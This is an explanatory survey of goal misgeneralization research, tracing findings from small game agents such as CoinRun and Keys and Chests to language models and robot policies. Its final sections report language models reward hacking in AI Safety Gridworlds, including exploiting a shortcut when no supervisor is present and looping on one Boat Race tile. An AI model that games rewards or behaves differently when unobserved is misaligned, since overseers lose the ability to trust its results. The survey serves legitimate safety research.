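# Findings from small game-playing agents and how well they transferred to large foundation models

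## Small game agents, large models and what counts as transfer

A game agent is a small neural network that learns to play one game or one family of games. Researchers in AI safety and in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have long used such agents as stand-ins for foundation models. A foundation model is a network that a developer pretrains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks, such as answering questions, describing pictures or steering a robot arm. Several well-known claims about how large models might misbehave, and about how far anyone can see inside them, were first demonstrated or closely studied early on in networks that play CoinRun, Sokoban, chess or Atari games. Such a finding transfers if it still holds when tested in a foundation model.

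### Learning from reward

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training changes the weights, also called parameters, a little at a time in the direction that improves a score, and they stay fixed once training ends. The numbers that pass through the layers for a particular input are called activations. One position in a layer is called a unit, which is either a neuron or, in networks that scan a picture with many small filters, a channel.

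Supervised learning scores a model against known right answers, which reinforcement learning (RL) does not have. Instead, the agent acts, the game occasionally gives a reward, and actions that lead to more reward become more likely. One example is CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin.

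The agent's policy maps what it observes to what it does, in practice by giving each available action a probability. Its value function estimates the reward still to come, with later reward counting for slightly less. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard definition of the return from time t, G = R(t) + γR(t+1) + γ²R(t+2) and so on, where R is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ is at most 1. The value is the average return expected under the current policy, given everything observed so far.

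Suppose reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and γ is 0.999, both realistic figures for CoinRun. The agent is in front of a saw, and its value estimate is only 6 because many earlier attempts ended at such spots. It jumps, clears the saw and reaches the coin 100 steps later, for a return of 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.05. This is about 3 above the estimate, so training makes that jump more likely in similar situations. If the agent had died, the return would have been 0, which is 6 below the estimate, and training would have made the jump less likely.

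In actor-critic training, the actor is the part of the network that outputs the policy, and the critic is the part that outputs the value. The policy's parameters change in proportion to (G − v) ∇log π(a), where G is the return, v is the critic's estimate of it, π(a) is the probability the policy assigned to action a, and ∇log π(a) is the direction in parameter space that makes a more probable. The update makes a more probable if the return was higher than the critic estimated and less probable if it was lower, and a larger difference produces a larger change. Training also moves the critic's estimates toward the actual returns. The CoinRun and Sokoban agents both learned by versions of this method.

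The calculation uses only a number and does not represent the coin itself, so a policy that runs to the right for any reason gets the same 9.05 as one that heads for the coin.

### The games

Atari is the oldest of these RL testbeds. Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling built an interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games and presented it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) as a platform for evaluating general agents. *GDI* (2021) restates the usual argument for the platform, which is that the games are varied enough to support a claim of generality, each is interesting enough to resemble problems met in practice, and outsiders made them, which keeps the experimenter's bias out of the design. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) credits the platform with prompting Deep Q-Networks, the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of the games.

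Atari games also had a serious weakness as a benchmark, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Each game unfolds in nearly the same way every time, so it is hard to tell a skill from a memorized sequence of moves. Much the same group at OpenAI had designed CoinRun to get around this problem. A program generates each CoinRun level from one of about four billion seed numbers, and the experimenter holds some levels back for testing. In the first experiments, agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted badly, doing much better on familiar levels than on new ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000.

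CoinRun then became the first of 16 games in the Procgen Benchmark, introduced in 2019. All 16 give the agent a 64 by 64 pixel image and use the same 15 actions. In one experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in Atari. The agents played the first several levels competently, but a test on shuffled levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

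Procgen also takes little compute. A full training run of 200 million steps takes about 24 hours on one graphics processor, and a run on the easy setting takes about three. Each run for the moved-coin experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) took about 30 hours. Researchers can therefore train a whole series of agents that differ in a single respect, such as how often the coin lies somewhere unusual, which nobody can do with the pretraining of a frontier language model. This lets them attribute a difference in behaviour to that respect with some confidence.

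Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the player notices, which is why researchers like to use the game to study planning. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 900,000 levels, each with 10 by 10 squares and four boxes. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. They recommend their network as a "model organism", a biologists' term for a species studied because it is convenient, such as the fruit fly.

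Chess is more realistic than simpler games but less practical to study. Programmers know how to write a chess engine by hand, so they know what look-ahead would consist of if a network had learned it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, chose chess as a compromise between realism and practicality. They studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine at the time, with its external search switched off. People have also developed many concepts for describing chess positions. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested when and where these concepts appear in DeepMind's AlphaZero as it trains. They used probes, which are simple models trained to predict a given property from a network's activations. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, co-wrote the paper.

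Othello-GPT is a game agent only in a loose sense, because it never tries to win. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, with no reward and no mention of the rules or board. The larger dataset contained 20 million randomly played games. The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible play. The true board position after any list of moves is easy to compute, so a researcher who suspects that the network tracks the board can check this square by square, which is not possible for most of what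 a language model might represent about the world.

### How foundation models differ

A foundation model for language is usually a transformer, like Othello-GPT. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers. RL comes next. The observation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model receives a reward when, for example, its answer to a math problem is correct.

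Actual training recipes have more steps. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, an extension to longer inputs, and training on preferences between answers. The RL stage also includes distillation, in which a model learns to imitate others. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory, pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, trained separate specialists by fine-tuning and RL, and distilled them into a single model.

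Pretraining before RL probably matters as much as size does. The CoinRun agent starts from random weights and learns everything it can do from the reward, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal before RL begins, presumably including some representation of what people usually want from a coin. An argument about what an agent can learn from reward alone may therefore not apply to language models, even where the RL algorithm is nearly the same.

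Even so, the difference in size is large. Mistral's Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), and DeepSeek's V4-Pro has more.

| Network | Task | Parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | one puzzle game | 1.29 million | Taufeeque and colleagues |
| Othello-GPT | legal Othello moves | about 25 million (from its 8 layers of width 512) | Li and colleagues |
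| Leela, policy network | chess | 109 million | Jenner and colleagues |
| Instella-MoE | language | 16 billion, 2.8 billion active per token | *Instella-MoE Technical Report* |
| Mistral Large 4 | language | 1 trillion | Stanciuc |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | language | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active per token | DeepSeek |

V4-Pro has more than a million times as many parameters as the Sokoban network. Leela is between them, at about the size of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, so "small" here partly means small by present standards.

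### Where the four claims come from

The claim most closely tied to games is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, even though the reward in training was correct. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of this worry to at least 2016, and credit Hubinger and colleagues with being among the first, in 2019, to distinguish a loss of skill from a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues later gave the first empirical demonstration in deep RL, with a CoinRun agent that runs past a displaced coin to the end of the level.

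Internal planning also has a good claim to have originated in work on games. The claim is that a network can choose its current move using an internal representation of later ones, without a built-in planner. Earlier work had suggested this, but Guez and colleagues found that it had not been comprehensively demonstrated and set out to do so, mainly in Sokoban. Their best network solved 99% of test levels, and it solved more when given extra time before its first move. They acknowledged that they judged planning only by behaviour, so whether the network contained anything that could be called a plan remained an open question until others investigated.

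The other two claims began in image classifiers. One is that single units are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces this observation to papers on artificial networks from 2015 to 2017, and notes that neuroscientists had reported something similar in brains. One of those papers, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), gives the example of a "grocery store" neuron that must respond both to rows of produce and to a storefront. The example is arguably mild, since these are two views of the same kind of place, but it still challenged the assumption that each neuron detects one type of thing.

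The remaining claim is that saliency maps, pictures of which parts of an input supposedly mattered for an output, are unreliable explanations. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed testing them by replacing a model's trained weights with random ones and drawing the map again. A map that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the model learned, and some popular methods produced such maps.

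Game agents were an early test for polysemantic units and saliency maps, but neither originated there, so research on game agents should get less credit if the same findings appear in large models. For example, image classifiers had already given reason to expect polysemantic neurons in language models, and game agents added one more kind of network that has them.

### What it means for a finding to transfer

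A finding counts as replicated if a comparable measurement in a foundation model gives the same result, and as changed if the phenomenon appears in a different form or only under different conditions. It counts as failed if a test that could have detected it did not. If nobody has run such a test, the finding is untested, even if the analogy is plausible.

The main difficulty in judging transfer is deciding whether two results are comparable. A probe that predicts a network's next action shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Testing for use requires a causal intervention, in which researchers edit the activations and check whether behaviour changes accordingly. Taufeeque and colleagues found that several of their Sokoban probes predicted well but had little effect on the agent when used to edit its activations. A probing result in a language model is therefore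 weaker evidence than an editing result in a game agent, and does not replicate it. Comparability also depends on the strength of the original claim. Jenner and colleagues call their chess result an existence proof, so a single convincing case of look-ahead in a language model would match it, but would not show that language models usually look ahead.

A small-agent study may yield a phenomenon, an explanation or a method that transfers to large models, and one of these can hold up when another fails, even within one small network. Li and colleagues reported that Othello-GPT represents the state of the board. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong, while slightly more complex probes got the error down to 1.7%. They concluded that the representation has no simple linear form. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World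 Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that it does. The first probes had been looking for black and white discs, but the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and linear probes worked once they used those labels. Li and colleagues were right that the network represents the board but wrong about the form of the representation.

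## How game agents come to pursue the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 standard CoinRun levels, where running right earns the same reward as seeking the coin, and then tested them with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned a proxy goal, which leads to the same behavior as the intended goal in training but can lead to different behavior elsewhere.

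Goal misgeneralization differs from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its designers specified the reward. A reward hacker scores well on the reward it trained on, but the CoinRun agent's reward was correct, and the agent scores badly on it when the coin is in a new place. Goal misgeneralization also differs from a loss of skill, where the agent dies or gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it might be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a competent agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

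These agents probably collect most of their coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to see how often an agent would run into it by chance. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so seeing it had some influence on them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found almost no difference in reward between visible and invisible coins.

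### What counts as a wrong goal

To call this a wrong goal, and not just a bad policy, one needs a test for whether behaviour is aimed at anything. Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction between agents, which act so as to maximize some reward, and devices, which follow a fixed rule for reacting to what they observe. Take a trajectory τ, the record of what a policy did in one episode, and ask how probable it is under each hypothesis:

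p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The agent mixture, p_agt(τ), sums the probability that something pursuing R would produce trajectory τ over every candidate reward function R, weighted by η_agt(R), the prior plausibility of R. p_agt(τ | R) is often set proportional to exp(R(τ)), so trajectories that earn more reward under R are exponentially more likely. The device mixture, p_dev(τ), is the same kind of sum over rules d. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the changed environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. By Bayes' rule, the probability of R given τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), which can be used to infer which goal the policy seems to pursue.

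The researchers tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid by comparing each trajectory's negative log-probability under the agent mixture and the device mixture, where lower means more probable. Trajectories that went to the goal's former location scored 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture, which marks them as goal-directed. Trajectories imitating a policy that had memorized one route and was lost anywhere else scored 72 and 69, which correctly marks them as not goal-directed. However, the researchers generated these trajectories by rule rather than taking them from trained networks, and the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, they had to rely on watching what the agent did. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls the definition semi-formal because it never specifies what counts as low reward.

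Shah and colleagues proposed a wider definition that is not limited to reinforcement learning. It also requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. This excludes an agent that could not have reached the coin. Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal internally, so "goal" here describes only behaviour.

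Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for the failure. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, because otherwise the agent memorizes sequences of moves. A proxy must also correlate with the intended goal in training, and much less or not at all in the new environment. They acknowledge that these conditions are weak, and almost any realistic task meets both. Whether the agent actually learns the proxy depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to find some solutions more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn the proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or brings reward more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and produced creatures that care about food and love.

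### Corners, gems and keys

The same paper has three more demonstrations. In the first maze game, a mouse must reach a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the upper right corner. When the experimenters put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner.

In a variant of the maze, the training target was a yellow diagonal line at a random location, so the agent could not use position as a cue. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). The training reward was the same whether the goal was lines or yellow things, so this choice is an error only if the designer wanted lines.

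In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the reward. In test levels the ratio was reversed, and the agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in the inventory display. The proxy, collecting keys, was a useful step towards the reward and easier to learn from, because keys turn up more often than opened chests.

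The CoinRun network contained at least two goals, one in its critic and one in its actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. An actor with the same goal as the critic would have stopped at the wall, where the estimated value peaked, but the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The critic had learned to value being at the wall and the actor had learned to move right, which they call a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The two goals presumably never conflicted in training, where the wall was solid. Even a critic with the correct values would therefore not guarantee an actor with the correct goal.

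### Following the anti-expert

Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe a failure that they came across by accident, rather than set up, in DeepMind's research on agents that learn by watching others. The agent moved through a three-dimensional world and had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, an expert bot often accompanied it, visiting the spheres in the right order and sometimes dropping out partway. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had gone.

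At test time, Shah and colleagues replaced the agent's partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, collected penalty after penalty, and did far worse than a random policy. This is striking because the agent receives its past reward as an input, so it had all the information it needed to detect the mistake. For comparison, they also turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. That is a loss of skill, and it lowers the score much less because doing nothing usually earns about zero. An extra training objective, predicting where the partner was, complicates the result. It did not reward following, but it may have made the partner unusually easy to learn to follow.

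Monster Gridworld is one of two further examples built by hand. The agent earns reward for apples, loses reward when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around. When tested for 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes. The failure was partial, as their behaviour fell between pursuing the intended goal and pursuing only shields. Training on 100-step episodes, which include some monster-free time, removed the failure.

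In Tree Gridworld, the agent never stops learning, and its own progress changes its environment. It earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are left. While the agent was bad at chopping, chopping faster was always better. Once it became good at it, it usually cleared the whole forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing.

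These examples show that goal misgeneralization can happen in varied settings, but not how often it happens. Shah and colleagues make the same point, noting that they designed many of their examples to fail.

### When training cannot separate two goals

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026), which is mainly about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, proves a general lemma about this situation. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. Suppose that training is ambiguous between the intended goal and another that diverges badly from it elsewhere, and that the training method may output any agent that is fully capable on the training distributions. Then the method may output an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations.

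The proof is short because an agent with the wrong goal does as well in training as one with the intended goal. The lemma shows that training leaves the learned goal undetermined, but does not predict that the agent will learn the wrong one. Real training methods favour some capable agents over others, and these biases could favour the intended goal. The lemma also applies only when the two goals earn exactly the same reward throughout training. In Monster Gridworld, the agent earned reward for apples and never for shields, so the rewards distinguished the two goals, but the agent still partly pursued the wrong one.

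Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was in a random place. Randomizing its position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomizing it in more levels reduced the failure further.

In a simplified calculation that ignores deaths and discounting, a policy that ignores the coin still collects it in the 98% of levels where it is in its usual place. If the policy also hits the coin by accident in half of the 2% of levels where it is placed randomly, and each coin is worth 10, its mean return is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 9.9. A coin-seeking policy gets 10, and this gap of 0.1 is the only training signal that distinguishes the two goals.

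A gap of 1% matters because it comes as one complete miss in every hundred episodes. Each miss gives a return of 0 where the critic expected nearly 10, which produces a large update. If an episode lasts 100 steps, a run of 200 million steps contains two million episodes, and a policy that ignored the coin throughout would miss it about 20,000 times. There is also little pressure to ignore the coin, because going for it loses no reward in the remaining 98% of levels.

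The 2% figure does not seem to generalize. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner of their maze and gradually enlarged that region. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. By contrast, when Shah and colleagues placed CoinRun's coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level.

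In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used three grid games to measure how many training levels must separate the proxy from the true goal before ordinary training produces an agent that pursues the true goal. In a cheese-in-the-corner maze and a version of Keys and Chests, agents pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels separated the two. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the dish was the proxy, 1% was enough.

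They also proved why a small α is risky. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and training stops once a policy's average return is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, some policy that fully pursues the proxy meets this condition, so training could produce it. In the coin example, the blind policy is 0.01 below the best on this scale, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum cannot be relied on to reject it.

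### Training on the worst levels

Their remedy is to stop averaging over a fixed mix of levels. The regret of a policy in a level is the best achievable return minus the return the policy actually gets:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where θ is the level and V the expected return. In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks the levels on which the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains on those. Against the coin-blind policy it would pick only levels with a displaced coin, and the average shortfall would rise from 0.1 to 5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the best on this objective is also within ε of the best possible return under any shift among the levels that the adversary can choose from.

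Actual adversaries are weaker than the one in the proof. One method stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them. Another, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to create similar ones. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when separating levels made up 1% of the training mix, while ordinary training needed about 10%. As these levels became rarer, the methods failed one after another, because an adversary cannot replay a level it has never encountered. When the mix contained none, ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its edits could create them.

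Keys and Chests exposed another weakness, in how regret is estimated. Estimating regret requires the best achievable return, for which the practical estimator substitutes the highest return so far on that level. Agents seldom score well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimator underestimates regret there. With this estimator, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers gave it the true maximum, computed by an algorithm that solves each level, it learned the right goal at every positive α they tried. Such solvers exist for small grid games, but hardly any exist for the open-ended tasks people want foundation models to do. The approach also assumes that the reward is still correct in the rare levels, where designers are most likely to have got it wrong.

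### Colour, shape and random seeds

When the reward fits more than one goal, something else in the training process must determine which one the agent learns. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a flaw in the original line-and-gem maze test, which had suggested that agents favour colour over shape. Shrinking the game image to the 64 by 64 pixels that the agent sees made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time, so in many trials the agent had no red line to choose.

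Researchers built a simpler maze where agents trained to reach a yellow line could always see both a yellow gem and a red line. Most agents still preferred the gem, but when a green line replaced the red one, many chose the line. This is because the agent receives colour as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent that has learned to spot the yellow line through the green channel can also see a green line, while an agent that uses the red channel cannot. Which channel it uses is arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the levels, can reverse the preference. In mazes with black backgrounds, the preference between red and green lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in how strongly agents favoured the gem over the red line.

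The channel account is incomplete, though. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background had only one channel to learn from, yet they split about evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers could not explain this split.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether one can predict an agent's preferences from its training history. They trained 12 agents, each to reach an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes. They then retrained eight copies of each agent, each copy on a different second goal, for a total of 108 agents including the originals. They tested the agents in 276 mazes, one for every pair of 24 objects. Some of these objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen as goals.

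The agents' preferences between such pairs were largely consistent, though nothing in training required this. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, similar to a chess rating. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.7% of cases across the full set of nearly 300 agents, including some trained with distractor objects.

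Features that appeared only in the first goal also kept much of their value to the agent after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued it more and learned less about the new features. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of weights for its colour and shape, and training raises the current goal's weights until they add up to a target. Suppose the target is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross then already has a value of 0.5, so retraining on it adds only 0.25 each to red and cross. The agent ends with red at 0.75, diamond at 0.5 and cross at 0.25, whereas training on the red cross alone would have put cross at 0.5.

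The full model accounts for some features being easier to learn than others and some being easily confused. A version that used only the last training stage had a prediction error about a third higher (0.204 against 0.151), but a version that ignored the order of the stages was almost as accurate as the full model (0.153). In these mazes, the order of an agent's training therefore matters much less on average than what it trained on.

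Brown and Young found that shape influenced agents more than colour on average, the reverse of the 2022 result. They attribute this to a known bias of convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, but that cannot be the whole explanation because the agents of Langosco and colleagues were convolutional too. The size of the objects may matter. In the original maze, a visible line or gem was often only one to four pixels, too small to show much shape, while Brown and Young drew each square of the maze at 16 by 16 pixels. But most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line after Ramanauskas and Şimşek fixed the visibility problem, so the choice of colours probably matters as well. Nobody seems to have run both designs with the same network.

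The newer rule also has exceptions within its own study. In Brown and Young's fitted model, the cross has a strength of 8.9, the ring and plus about 6.1, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. Red and blue both outweigh the diamond, and the agent trained on a red diamond did strongly prefer red objects. They trained each agent with only one seed, so their averages deserve more trust than any single case. Goal misgeneralization has appeared in every one of these set-ups, but the rule about which feature an agent follows has not carried over, even from one convolutional maze agent to another.

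## Wrong goals in language models and robot policies

Shah and colleagues also looked for goal misgeneralization outside games, and two of their 2022 examples are language models. Both are weaker evidence than the CoinRun agent, for reasons that also apply to much of the later work on language models.

### Gopher and InstructGPT

The first example uses Gopher, a DeepMind language model. The prompt contained ten sample dialogues about evaluating arithmetic expressions, each with two unknown variables whose values the model had to get from the user. DeepMind (2022) reported that Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When an expression had none, Gopher still output a redundant question such as "What's 6?", and it never gave an answer without at least one question first.

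Gopher's weights were not changed, so the ten dialogues serve as its training data. They fit two rules equally well, asking for whatever is missing and always asking something first, and Gopher followed the second. In a companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, the researchers recall that they designed the task to produce roughly this failure and that their first attempt succeeded. One reader objected that crediting a language model with goals is awkward, and that Gopher had just matched a pattern badly. The example still counts because neither definition of goal misgeneralization requires an internal goal, but the only harm to the user is an unnecessary question.

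The researchers left other attempts out of the paper. For instance, they suspected that a model that summarized news articles might learn that stating real-world facts is important, and would then invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. The model did sometimes make things up, but their overall impression was that it did "weird stuff", which they could not describe as competent pursuit of a wrong goal. The published examples are therefore a selection, and the omitted ones suggest that language models in strange situations often fail in ways that no simple goal explains.

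InstructGPT is harder to classify. OpenAI trained it on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it would give detailed advice on the best way to rob a grocery store. Shah and colleagues conjectured that this was goal misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls the example speculative. OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of the other two criteria, so detailed advice on robbery may have earned high ratings. In that case, the reward was flawed and the model was reward hacking. When asked, the InstructGPT team guessed that raters would have disagreed with one another. According to the companion post, the model misgeneralized if the raters would have preferred a polite refusal, and otherwise it did what the ratings rewarded. The post leaves the answer open and predicts that such questions will get harder as systems become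 more complicated.

### What a clean test would need

A CoinRun agent gets its goal only from the reward, while a language model has at least three sources: its pretraining text, the feedback in later training, and the prompt. If the model does the wrong thing, the prompt may have been unclear, an association from pretraining may have overridden a clear prompt, or RL may have taught the model a proxy for the intended goal.

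A close counterpart of the CoinRun experiment would train a language model by RL on a correct reward that fits two goals, then test it in situations where those goals require different actions. The prompt would have to make the intended goal unambiguous, and the model would have to show that it still had the skill to reach that goal.

The distinction affects how one should respond to a failure. One can repair a flawed reward, but if the reward was correct all along, there is nothing in it to repair. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* makes a similar point about loss of skill. A policy might plan using one learned model of how the world changes and another of how much reward each outcome brings. A better model of the world should make the policy less clumsy, but if the reward model is biased, it also makes the policy better at pursuing the wrong thing.

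### Keys without doors

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how a goal in the prompt competes with older associations. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, text drawings of mazes and asked it to walk to a goal square one step at a time. The model received no reward and no training on the task. Because the whole maze was visible, they could compute the best moves and count how often the model made one. The share of best moves fell from 97.3% on 7 by 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids.

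They then rotated the mazes, reflected them, or swapped the start with the goal, none of which made the mazes harder. These changes made no significant difference. The mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained kept going to the corner where the cheese used to be, but this model showed no such preference for a location.

The model did tend to pick up keys it didn't need. In mazes where a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In other mazes, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key 67.3% of the time, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

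Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt conflicts with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. The model's behavior resembles that of the agent in Keys and Chests, which gathered keys it could not use, but that agent had learned from its own reward to collect keys, whereas the language model had presumably read about games. The system prompt also explained what keys and doors do, which may have made the key seem important. The effect is also much milder. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of the mazes with a useless key and no door, so the key distracted it without replacing its goal.

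The same study offers a way to distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief. The researchers trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations, then used the predictions to reconstruct a rough map of the maze as the model represented it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been optimal on the reconstructed map. Some of this agreement must be chance, since an open grid often allows two equally good moves out of four. Still, it suggests that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a wrong goal. The causal evidence is weak, because editing the activations changed the model's choices only when the researchers edited every layer at once.

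### AI Safety Gridworlds in text

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small games from 2017. In five of the games, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score for what the designer wanted, so a high reward with a low hidden score is reward hacking. Goal misgeneralization could occur only in the other four, where the reward is correct.

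The researchers first tested four models that had not been trained on the games. Each played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The prompt described the grid and the available actions but not the objective, so that the models would not recognize a safety test.

In one game, Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut is penalized in the visible reward only when a supervisor is present, but always in the hidden score. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. Boat Race rewards entering arrow tiles in the right direction, although the designer wants the agent to complete laps. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow tile, for a visible reward of 9.43 and a hidden score of 12.66. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit, but it earned less visible reward than completing laps did. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger model from Alibaba, completed laps and got a visible reward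 of 24.07 and a hidden score of 48.42.

Leaving the objective out of the prompt also makes it hard to say what the models got wrong. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They conclude that an unclear prompt is not the main cause, because they consider this still far below what the Thinking model scored without the instruction. But that instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models.

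The RL experiments give clearer evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the games. The training method compares several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces the better ones. Before training, the models scored close to the minimum on everything. Afterwards, the two largest models earned about 22 points of visible reward in Boat Race by stepping back and forth, with a hidden score near 0. They found this trick early and never completed a full lap that training could have reinforced. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the result. This is a textbook case of reward hacking, and it shows that reward hacking carries over from small agents to language models, but it is different from the failure in CoinRun.

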